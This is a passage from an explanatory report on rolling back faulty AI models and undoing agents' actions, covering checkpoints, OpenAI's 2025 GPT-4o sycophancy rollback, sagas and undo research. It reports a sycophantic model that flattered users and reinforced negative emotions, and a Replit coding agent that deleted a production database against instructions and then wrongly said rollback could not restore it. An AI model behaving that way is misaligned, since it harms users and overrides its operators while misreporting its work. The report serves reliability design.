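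When a system limits the number of saved copies, they cover less time the busier it is. Hermes, one of the agents that Wu and colleagues studied, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. It can save one in each conversation turn that changes files, so an afternoon's work could push out the last clean copy. LangGraph and Cline set no default limit. Many designs offer no earlier version to restore. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed.

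Anyone who suspects a fault should therefore stop the system from deleting old checkpoints before investigating. In the house that kept 14 checkpoints, the controller deleted the one from night 9 when it saved night 23. If the occupants had acted one evening earlier, they could still have restored it.

### Carrying out a rollback

The engineer first finds when the fault started. If a test can reveal the fault, the engineer runs it on the middle checkpoint, then on the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Searching 30 checkpoints this way takes at most five tests, provided that the fault stayed in the model once it appeared.

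A test can still date the start of the problem too late. The night 10 checkpoint has learned from one day of false readings and weeks of true ones, so it may perform almost perfectly. The date of the cause is better evidence than the date of the first visible symptom. A second thermometer's log would date the first false readings to the morning of day 10, which makes night 9 the last clean checkpoint.

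Slow decline is harder to date, because each version may look almost as good as the one before. Lonkar calculates how these losses can add up when an organisation keeps replacing the version it uses as its standard for comparison. If the organisation replaces the standard five times and may lose 1 percentage point each time, and the current version may be 2 points below the latest standard, the total loss can reach 7 points. Keeping one old version as a permanent standard makes this decline visible.

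The engineer then tests the chosen checkpoint on current data, because old test results show only that the model worked under old conditions. In the house, the engineer would first add 2 °C to every temperature recorded since day 10. Otherwise, the model that had learned the sensor's error would score better on the test.

The number of test cases matters too. Lonkar's method runs two versions on the same cases, scores each answer from 0 to 1 and averages the differences. It then subtracts a margin for chance:

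lower bound = average difference − √(2 ln(1/e) / n)

Here n is the number of independent cases and e is the accepted chance that the bound is too high. Suppose the older model scores 0.08 better on average and the engineer sets e at 5%. With 600 cases, the margin is 0.10 and the lower bound is −0.02, so the older model might actually be worse. With 2,400 cases, the margin falls to 0.05 and the bound rises to 0.03, which supports the rollback. Negative flips can still occur when the average improves, so the engineer should also compare results for each important group of cases.

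If the older model passes, the operator gives it a small share of the traffic. Suppose the model fails badly on one request in 10,000, and the service handles a million requests a day. If the model gets 1% of the traffic, the operator has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

Lonkar recommends deciding before the trial which conditions should stop it and who has the authority to do so. The version on trial should not keep learning, or the operator will be monitoring something different from what passed the test. If an agent can change records or trigger outside actions, the paper suggests running it in shadow mode or with human approval instead of giving it live traffic.

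The operator also has to weigh caution against the harm the faulty model is doing. During a three-day trial of the earlier version on 1% of traffic, the faulty model still handles the other 99%. If the fault is dangerous, a shorter trial or a temporary fallback mode makes more sense. Once the trial succeeds, the operator switches the remaining traffic to the earlier version and keeps a copy of the faulty one for investigation.

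Learning should stay paused after the switch if the false records are still there. The heating controller relearns from its records every night, so if it returns to the night 9 version in the evening, it could learn the sensor's error again before morning. Replay on corrected data can prevent that.

### ChatGPT's rollback in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. The updated model, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

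In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a second post, it wrote that the update had combined several changes, which drew on user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal, a score that makes some kinds of response more likely during training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

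Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, people in a small trial seemed to like the model, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

In Lonkar's simulation, an update process received ten candidate updates at a time, some helpful and some harmful, over 3,000 runs. When the scoring overrated every candidate by 0.25, a gate that relied on the scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 runs. A gate that checked the scores against a separate reference accepted no harmful updates. The simulation used invented numbers and assumed that the reference was sound, but the same problem affects rollback. If a sycophantic model is released because users approve of it, their approval may also make the better,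 older model look worse.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began the full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The rollback ended about four days after the release was completed.

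Rollback suited this case because OpenAI noticed the fault within days and still had the previous version. The prompt change was faster but only partly fixed the fault, and such an emergency instruction needs to be removed or retested once the old model is back. Rollback alone also wouldn't remove memories that ChatGPT had saved during those four days, and OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

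### Users ask for GPT-4o back

Just over three months later, many users wanted OpenAI to reverse an update that the company regarded as an improvement. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that the removal came without a notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

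GPT-5 also had a router that chose a model for each request. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the router angered many users. Willison thought automatic selection made the responses much less predictable. He quoted a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and emotional nuance, and who found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work.

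OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. This reversal was gentler than April's because users who preferred GPT-5 could keep it. But maintaining several models is expensive, and paying users still depended on OpenAI's willingness to do it.

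The return lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had built what it learned from the complaints into newer models. On a service of ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in their custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

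Some users tried to build replacements for GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Others were still campaigning in October 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described one campaigner's proposal that OpenAI release the model's parameters as an archive (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). The campaigner did not ask for the training data or methods, and OpenAI would not have had to keep running the model.

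Developers could use GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models. The earliest version was due to end there on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's deprecations page lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the other two dated versions of the main text model.

The two episodes show that users and providers may disagree about which version is faulty. The demand for GPT-4o's return was good evidence that GPT-5 served some people worse, but weaker evidence that the older model was good for them, since OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison also relayed a point from Casey Fiesler, a professor who had discussed the issue on TikTok, that someone who relies on a model for advice may be harmed by suddenly losing it. Even a justified replacement therefore needs a transition period.

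### Pinned versions and feed resets

Developers can avoid surprise updates by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated model such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of a general name that points to whichever model is current. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one such general name, chat-latest, whose underlying model the company regularly updates. Developers who pin a version decide when to move to a new model. They can also move back by changing the name in their program, as long as the provider still runs the old model.

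OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks. The notice for the last GPT-4o versions is dated 14 October 2026, three months before their shutdown. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) stop working when the base model is shut down. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will also be unable to start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-serve platform, so they cannot rebuild a lost version there.

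OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets Enterprise and Edu workspaces turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. Only a customer who has a copy of the parameters and computers that can run them can keep a version indefinitely. Staying on an old version blocks helpful corrections as well as harmful changes.

People who use recommendation feeds usually can't restore a version from an earlier date. TikTok introduced a refresh option in 2023, and Instagram announced a similar reset in 2024. Each clears the basis for a person's recommendations and lets the service learn again from new activity. A rollback could return the feed to its state a month ago, but these resets return it to something like a new user's. Someone who resets after five good years and two bad weeks therefore loses what the service learned in the good years as well.

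A partial reset can preserve more of what the system has learned than a full reset. On YouTube, for example, a viewer who lent a phone to a child for an afternoon can delete individual videos from the watch history. But the viewer has to find the misleading records and may miss some. A full reset is better when the unwanted influence is spread across thousands of views.

Neither kind of reset necessarily changes what the service has learned from everyone together. A recommender built like Monolith has some parameters for each user and others that all users share. If it erased one person's parameters and history, that person's past clicks would still have a small influence on the shared parameters.

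### Rollback in cars and medical devices

In October 2021 Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of FSD Beta, driver-assistance software that customers were testing on public roads, and returned to version 10.2. Drivers had reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked unexpectedly. Tesla released a corrected version within days. It also filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator for 11,704 vehicles, and attributed the fault to a communication failure between two onboard chips.

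The learned parameters were therefore not the cause. Returning to the complete earlier release removed the fault, but restoring only the old neural networks probably would not have. The rollback did not require a finished diagnosis, but it did require an earlier version that still ran on the same hardware and that drivers had already used on the road.

Manufacturers of medical devices may also need legal permission to change the software. In the United States, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024 covers "predetermined change control plans", which manufacturers use to get specified model updates authorised in advance. A plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their risks.

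Replacing a faulty model with its predecessor is also a software change, so it makes sense to plan for it in the release procedures. These could specify which results trigger a rollback, which version to restore and how hospitals will learn of the change. Under separate FDA guidance from 2017, a manufacturer will probably not need a new submission if it changes software solely to return a device to the specification of its most recently cleared version.

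A cleared version can still perform badly if conditions have changed since it was cleared. Suppose a hospital has replaced its scanners, and the newer model has learned to read their images. The old model would still meet its original specification but might make more errors on today's patients.

### When the world has changed

Drift can leave even a clean old model out of date. Liu and colleagues designed Monolith to handle this problem, because a person's interests can change within minutes. A recommender restored from last month also lacks parameters for videos and users added since.

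Sometimes the faulty model itself has caused the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the data that people produce when a model with parameters θ is in use. People respond to the model, so a different θ produces different data, whereas in ordinary machine learning the data would be the same whichever model was running.

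This complicates a rollback. The old model learned from D(θ_old), but once restored, it initially receives data closer to D(θ_faulty), because the faulty model has shaped people's habits. Those habits may or may not return to their earlier pattern over time.

A simple invented case shows the effect. A video service predicts how many minutes a day someone will spend on gambling videos, and shows more of them when the prediction is higher. Suppose the person's actual viewing follows this rule:

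minutes watched = 10 + 0.5 × predicted minutes

Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes of gambling videos a viewer will watch, and the viewer watches 10 minutes plus half the predicted number. A prediction of 20 is correct, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A faulty model then predicts 30, so the service shows more gambling videos and viewing rises to 25 minutes. The old model's prediction of 20 looks 5 minutes too low if the service tests it on this recent data. But if the service restores the old model and the viewer still follows the same rule, viewing falls back to 20 minutes and the prediction becomes correct again.

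Retraining on the recent data would be slower. The retrained model would predict 25, viewing would fall to 22.5, and each further round would halve the remaining error. The error shrinks only because viewing responds weakly to the prediction. If each additional predicted minute led to more than one additional minute of viewing, each retraining would move the prediction further from the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

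The campaign to keep GPT-4o may be a real-world example. VentureBeat reported one person's view that the model had catered to people so well that it shaped them to resist its retirement. The campaign alone doesn't prove this, because people also object to losing a tool that suits their work. The two explanations call for different responses, because a better replacement would satisfy people who had lost a useful tool, but people whom the model had made dependent might reject any replacement.

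The heated house has the same problem on a small scale. The occupants could restore the estimate of heat needs from night 9 and keep the schedule from night 23, which reflects more of their new working hours. But that schedule also includes the six evenings when they turned the target down to 18 °C only because the controller was overheating the room. That setting produced a true 20 °C with the old sensor but would produce 18 °C with the new one, so the mixed version would leave them cold in the evenings. They would do better to restore everything from night 9, enter the new hours by hand and keep nightly learning off until someone has corrected the records.

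## Undoing actions the system has already taken

Restoring the night 9 checkpoint gives the heated house a sound model again, but it does not bring back the fuel that the controller burned while the sensor read 2 °C too low. Restoring an earlier version of a system can improve only its later decisions. Someone has to separately repair the effects of what the system has already done, and some of those effects cannot be undone.

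### Internal state and effects on the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides what a software agent changes into two layers. The first is the agent's internal state, such as the conversation so far and the information it has collected. A program can always restore this by cutting the record back to an earlier point. The second is the outside world, including files, bookings and other people's inboxes. How far anyone can restore it depends on what the agent did.

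Reversing an agent's work seems to be common. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. The figure shows a demand for undoing agents' actions, but it doesn't measure how often undoing them worked.

Restoring only the internal layer can cause new errors. Suppose an assistant pays an invoice and then crashes, and its operator restores it from an accurate copy made before the payment. The restored assistant has no record of having paid, so it may pay again. Wu and colleagues found such mismatches between a system's records and its past actions even after correct restorations.

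Attaching a unique number to each payment request can prevent double payment, because the bank ignores a second request with the same number. The number should come from the invoice. If the assistant generates a number for each attempt, it will generate a new one after the restoration and the bank will accept both payments.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai and colleagues classify actions by their effect on the world. Reading a file changes nothing, so nobody needs to undo it. A reversible action has an exact inverse:

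action, then its inverse = no change

Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it returns the folder to its earlier state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no compensation, or none that is practical.

How far an action can be undone depends on when someone tries, who tries, and which effects count. A shop may take back a purchase for 30 days and refuse on day 31. A customer cannot reverse a bank transfer alone, though the bank sometimes can. The fuel burned to heat the house cannot be recovered, but the sensor's manufacturer could refund what the fuel cost.

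Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to adapt to a change of plan is limited by what it has already done. A better planner cannot unsend an email. They measure this limit with a ratio:

reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or are reversible / all tools available

If nine of an agent's 12 tools only read data or make reversible changes, its ratio is 0.75. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with 20 tools, of which only the payment tool makes irreversible changes, scores 0.95 even if it makes a payment in every task.

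The paper also gives a rule for how far back to go when a user changes an instruction midway. The agent returns to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. If a traveller changes the destination after the agent has compared calendars, booked a flight and reserved a hotel, the agent cancels both bookings but keeps the calendar comparison. In tests, this rule matched the quality of a complete restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps of finished work. However, the researchers simulated the tools, so the tests don't show what happens when a real airline refuses a cancellation.

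### Sagas

Database engineers dealt with partly finished work long before software agents existed. A long transaction could hold on to parts of a database and delay many short transactions. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the steps already completed.

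A trip makes a simple example. The agent books a flight (T1) and a hotel (T2), but cannot get a hire car (T3). It then runs the compensations, C2 for the hotel and C1 for the flight, in reverse order:

T1 → T2 → T3 fails → C2 → C1

Cancelling the flight might cost the traveller €40. The hotel booking may also have held the last room for an hour, and cancelling it does not bring back a guest who went elsewhere in that time. Using a saga means accepting such effects in return for letting other people work while it runs.

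A step without a compensation should come last. For example, an agent should book the flight and hotel before buying a non-refundable concert ticket. Each compensation must also be safe to repeat, because a cancellation request may fail and need another attempt.

Somebody has to define these compensations in advance, which is manageable for a booking program with fixed steps but harder for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. A saga is also designed for failures that the system notices during the task. If an operator discovers a fault six hours later, hundreds of people may have used the system in the meantime.

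### Rewind, repair, replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail store built for that situation. The work mainly addressed mistakes by the people who run servers, which earlier studies had found to be the root cause of roughly 20% to 50% of outages. Operators could already restore a backup, but they then lost all the mail that had arrived since the backup was made.

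Suppose an engineer installs a badly configured spam filter at 9:00 and notices at 15:00 that it is deleting invoices. In the rewind step, the system restores everything on the server, from the operating system to the mailboxes, to its state just before 9:00. In the repair step, the engineer corrects the filter or makes any other change. In the replay step, the server reprocesses the mail that arrived after 9:00 and repeats users' requests, using the corrected filter. This kind of replay does not rerun a model's learning.

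Brown and Patterson restored the server's earlier data because reversing the faulty actions one by one would require the system to account for every kind of damage, and some might be missed. Copying the later data back would then have overwritten the repair with the faulty filter's results, so they repeated the requests instead.

The system therefore keeps a log of what users asked for. A program between the users and the server records each request in a form such as "delete this message", with the message's unique name. It converts relative times into absolute ones and keeps requests in their original order wherever the order affects the result. The server uses the same code to replay requests as to handle everyday ones, so ordinary use should expose bugs before an emergency.

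Replay can still contradict what people have already seen. If someone read a message at 11:00 and the corrected filter removes it, the message disappears from that person's mailbox. The system detects such contradictions and runs a compensation, which could be a note explaining the removal. Changes to messages that nobody has seen need no explanation. In *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, an earlier paper on the same idea, Brown and Patterson acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish recoverable changes from non-recoverable ones.

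The prototype slowed the e-mail service only slightly and could keep days or weeks of requests on one disk. But e-mail suits the method unusually well, because all requests arrive through a few standard protocols that one program can monitor. An agent that works with dozens of outside services has no single place to record everything. Repeating a request to a language model may also produce a different answer, so replay could introduce new errors while removing old ones.

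### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever performs the undo must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. Finally, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of an employee's former access rights provides the record needed to restore them, but an agent that is not allowed to grant access still cannot do so. Once a stranger has read a public post, the agent cannot fully undo it, even by deleting it a minute later.

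Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions in a scale of five classes, each with a suggested level of autonomy.

| Class | Recovery | Illustration | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to recover | Reading a calendar | Act |
| R1 | Exact restoration | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | An acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
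| R3 | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4 | None | Sending a confidential file to a customer | Never act alone |

They then compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. They rated 333 of the tools R0, meaning that they change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable.

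These ratings are drafts the researchers made with AI assistance, and the only review gives little reason to rely on them. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Even under these conditions, Sufi's ratings matched the registry for only 75 tools (50.7%). Sufi chose a stricter class for 67 tools and a more lenient one for six.

The disagreement is greatest over the "exactly restorable" rating, where a mistake would be most harmful. The review sample included all 31 tools that the registry had given that rating, but Sufi gave it to only two tools in the whole sample. Part of the difference comes from an unclear rule about side effects. For example, a calendar change may be easy to reverse, but it can also send a notification that someone reads. The 57% therefore describes one draft registry and is not a measured rate of irreversible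 harm.

The tools' own labels do not solve the problem. The protocol lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but has no label for an action whose effects a later action can offset. For 20 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, a system relying on the developers' labels would act without asking, even though the registry calls for approval.

### Changes made after the mistake

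Even an exact restoration can do damage if other people have since changed the same thing. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit from someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit every time.

A three-way merge did better. It compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and as it is now. Suppose the agent put a wrong price in the second paragraph, and a colleague then added a delivery date to the fifth. Comparing the first two versions shows what the agent changed, and comparing the last two shows what the colleague changed. The merge can then remove the wrong price and keep the date. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

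The third method restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It never destroyed later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place if someone had edited the file since.

The same problem appeared in Git, a program for tracking versions of code, and in a small database. After a colleague saved a new version in Git, the command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's work and kept the agent's. In the database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so it would have passed a check against its original state. A proper check must also confirm that later legitimate work is still there.

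For a single value, a simple condition gives good protection:

if the present value is still the one the agent wrote, restore the old value; otherwise, stop and ask

If an agent changes an order from 10 boxes to 100 and a colleague corrects it to 12, this undo leaves the order at 12 because the value is no longer 100. In the experiments, such conditional updates always preserved later changes. The changes always came one after another, however, so the experiments did not test what happens if someone edits a record during the undo.

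### Agents that rewind their own work

Some agents can undo part of their own work without waiting for a person. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that saves a checkpoint of the agent's conversation record and the files in its working folder each time the language model makes a decision. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The program restores the record and files, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

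The note is a deliberate exception to the rollback. Without the note, the agent would have no record of the failed attempt and might repeat it.

The researchers adapted 82 engineering tasks from existing benchmarks. An agent using GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them without the program and 87.8% with it. The researchers also continued each of 50 failed runs from the same point, with and without the program. The ordinary agent rescued 8% of the runs, and the agent that could rewind rescued 30%. The improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers created.

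Some incomplete rewinds were worse than none. When the program restored the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for the agent that could not rewind. The agent was then working from an old record while its files still contained changes from the abandoned attempt. Leaving out the note reduced success to 51.2%. When the program restored the files but not the conversation, success was 65.9%, slightly higher than without any rewind.

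Compensating for an action can fail to restore what was lost, as one task shows. An agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and produce a catalogue, while preserving six deliberately malformed image files. A wrong setting overwrote them with valid files. The ordinary agent created new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs each time, and failed in all 26 attempts. The rewinding agent returned to the point just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and completed the task.

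AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service, and if the agent rewinds to a point before it sent a request, it may send that request again. AgentRewind also depends on an outside check to detect when work has stalled. In the main tests, the agent received a message about the first unmet requirement after every submission, but few real tasks provide this feedback.

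Measured recovery rates like these are unusual. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, 27 of which had a rollback mechanism, and found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. They call their counts estimates, not a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so a careless search probably doesn't explain the gap.

Other designs show a person what an undo would achieve and let them decide. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that operates ordinary applications through their screens. Before a rollback, TaskVM lists the steps it would reverse and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. It restored protected information in four of six trials, while two comparison agents without an undo command did so in none of eight.

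In a study with 37 participants, people trusted TaskVM more than a chat interface and felt more in control of recovery when using it. The agent's work had the same results in both conditions, so the study shows that the display raised confidence but doesn't show that it improved recovery. That confidence is justified only if the actions are labeled correctly.

### Doors, lights and heaters

The right state to restore a physical device to depends on present conditions. Returning a front door to its state an hour ago might unlock it after everyone has left. Norris, Celik and colleagues (2020) therefore designed IoTRepair, a system for connected homes that looks for a past situation resembling the present one.

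In their example, a presence sensor is stuck at "home", so the front door stays unlocked after the occupants leave. The system ignores the faulty sensor and uses the motion sensor, which detects no movement. Its history contains 53 cases without movement. In three, someone was at home and the door was unlocked. In the other 50, everyone was away and the door was locked. The system chooses the more frequent situation and locks the door.

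This guess is well founded but can be wrong, because in the same history someone is at home in about 6% of the cases without movement. Locking the door does little harm to a person asleep upstairs, though it might shut out someone sitting in the garden. For a heater or a medical device, a 6% chance of error could be unacceptable. Locking the door also doesn't remove a burglar who has already come in.

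IoTRepair does not carry out partial rollbacks. If restoring a safe state means closing a window and turning off a heater, and the window motor is broken, it changes neither. This avoids untested combinations, but it can leave a heater running that the system could have turned off. A better rule would let the designer name actions that are safe to take alone, such as turning off a heater.

In a simulated home with 17 devices and 11 applications, the full system reduced incorrect device states by an average of 50.01%. It also restarted devices and switched to duplicate sensors, so rollback accounts for only part of the reduction. Norris and colleagues assumed that a separate program would identify each faulty device accurately and promptly, but in the heated house, nobody identified the faulty sensor for 15 days.

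### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups and a one-click way to restore a project. He added that Replit was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

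Lemkin recovered the data because Replit had kept a copy that the agent's commands had not destroyed, and he had the authority to restore it. If the agent's permissions had also let it delete the backups, one mistake could have destroyed them along with the original data. What the agent said about the backups nearly prevented the recovery. A language model can make confident claims about backups without checking whether any exist, so a user should test the restore function or ask the provider before giving up.

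Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes was also just text for the model to follow. Removing the agent's permission to write to the production database would have blocked the deletion even if the model ignored the instruction.

### Save first, and ask where nothing can be saved

The practical rule for designers is to have the system save the earlier state before it acts, and ask a person first when the action can't be undone. To enforce saving, Waghmare and Sufi have the operator specify, for each action, what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If saving fails, the action returns to its stricter class. In their file tests, the system held back the edit every time a copy was unavailable.

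Requiring an agent to ask before it acts can interrupt it often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules, including a safeguard against sending out data that the agent had read, to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The rules would have paused the agents 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. Saving a copy makes recovery possible, but letting the agent skip the question after saving one removed just one of the 1,904 pauses, because the exception covered only certain additions to private files.

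Changing the tools can do more. Zhai and colleagues suggest making actions reversible by default, adding ways to compensate for them and postponing irreversible steps. A delete command can move files to a bin for 30 days, and an e-mail program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. During that time, the user can fully undo the action, so the agent needs to ask for approval less often. The delay needs a fixed end, however, because someone who deletes a medical record for privacy wants it gone.

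## Correcting the data

Refunding the cost of the wasted fuel and restoring the night 9 model would still leave 15 days of false temperatures in the controller's records, and the controller would learn from them the next night. Correcting those temperatures keeps the error from returning, but only if the correction covers every place where the error is stored.

### Four places to correct

The same error can be in the live input, a stored profile or memory, the training records and the model's learned rule. Correcting it in one place does not automatically correct it in the others.

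| Place | Correction in the heated house | What it repairs | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live input | Replace the sensor | Readings from now on | Old readings and everything learned from them |
| Stored profile or memory | Change the saved evening target from 18 °C back to 20 °C | Decisions that look up this entry | The records from which the system may write the entry again |
| Training record | Add 2 °C to the false readings | What the next training learns from them | The present parameters, old checkpoints and copies elsewhere |
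| Learned rule | Lower the estimate of how much heat the house needs | The system's behaviour, at once | The false records, which can bring the error back at the next training |

Correction has to start with the live input, because a faulty sensor keeps adding false records while someone cleans up the old ones. How much else needs correcting depends on the error. Suppose a bank clerk types a customer's monthly income as €300 instead of €3,000. Retyping it fixes the loan application, but the customer's profile may still have a "low income" flag calculated from the old figure. The bank's lending model may also have learned from the case, though one wrong record among a million will hardly have changed it. If a faulty form dropped the last zero from every application at one branch, most of the harm could be in the model.

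### Provenance

Nobody can correct copies they don't know about. Provenance is the record of which outputs and models came from which data. An engineer can use it to look for the data behind a bad output, or to list everything made from a false record.

In the house, the controller used a reading from day 12 in that night's learning, so the reading influenced every later checkpoint. It may also have gone into a monthly energy report and a model that the manufacturer trains on data from thousands of homes. If the manufacturer kept no record of which homes supplied which data, the household could correct its own controller and then receive part of the old error in the next software update. A complete correction therefore requires knowing each record's source and time, any conversions applied to it, and the later files and models that used it. Changing those files and models can break programs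 that depend on them, so the owners of those programs need to know as well.

A trained model cannot replace such records. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) shows that the model and the unwanted data are not always enough to remove that data's influence, because training may have discarded information that the repair needs. For example, if a program keeps only the highest temperature it has seen and that reading turns out to be false, the right answer is the second-highest reading, which the program did not keep.

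Keeping every record in case it needs correction conflicts with deleting personal data promptly. The records also have to be trustworthy. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) uses hashes, short codes calculated from each file, to detect later changes, but acknowledges that they don't protect against an operator who can replace both a file and its hash.

### Replaying the heating records

With the new sensor in place, the occupants pause nightly learning and restore the clean checkpoint from night 9. The controller stores a reading every 5 minutes, or 288 a day, so days 10 to 24 contain 15 × 288 = 4,320 readings. Someone adds 2 °C to each one. The controller then replays its nightly learning once for each of the 15 days.

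Suppose the heater ran at 50% power on a cold evening while the faulty sensor showed 20 °C. The controller learned from the original record that holding 20 °C takes 50% power. The corrected record shows the true temperature, 22 °C, so the controller can learn from it that holding 20 °C takes less power.

Replay also lets the controller relearn the occupants' new working hours, which rollback alone would lose. The occupants changed their hours on day 15, and the records still contain the ten days of adjustments they have made since.

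Two details could spoil the result. First, the sensor failed during the morning of day 10, and the readings before then were right. If it failed at 7 a.m., adding 2 °C to that day's first 84 readings would make them false. Second, the target was set to 18 °C on six evenings, which would be too cold with an accurate sensor. Adding 2 °C to every recorded target would not help, because it would also raise the usual 20 °C to 22 °C. The simplest repair is to ask the occupants what they wanted and delete the six changes if they only wanted relief from the overheating.

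If nobody knew the size of the sensor's error, the household could delete the false readings and replay only the adjustments. The controller would then keep its estimate from night 9 of the heat needed and still learn the new hours.

*Unlearning at Scale* applies replay to language models with billions of parameters. It repeats the recorded training without the deleted data, and can reach exactly the same parameters as a run that never included that data. The match is exact only with the recorded software, hardware and settings, on a single graphics processor. The method cannot repair a model whose developer kept no records of the original training, and the researchers did not test a long series of deletions. The heating controller is an easier case, because its whole history fits in a small file.

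### From a complaint to the responsible records

The household knew when its fault began, but users often know only that a result looks wrong. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes Rain, a system for databases that starts from a user's complaint about a result. Suppose a shop's dashboard counts the customers a model predicts will leave, and the count suddenly falls from 500 to 200. The user marks the point and enters "this should be 500". Rain then looks for the smallest set of training records whose removal would resolve the complaint.

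Rain uses influence functions to choose which records to remove, since n records have 2ⁿ subsets, too many to test. These functions estimate how the model's parameters would change if a record had slightly less weight in training. From this, Rain calculates how far removing each record would move the disputed count. It removes the records with the most helpful estimated effect, retrains the model and ranks the remaining records again.

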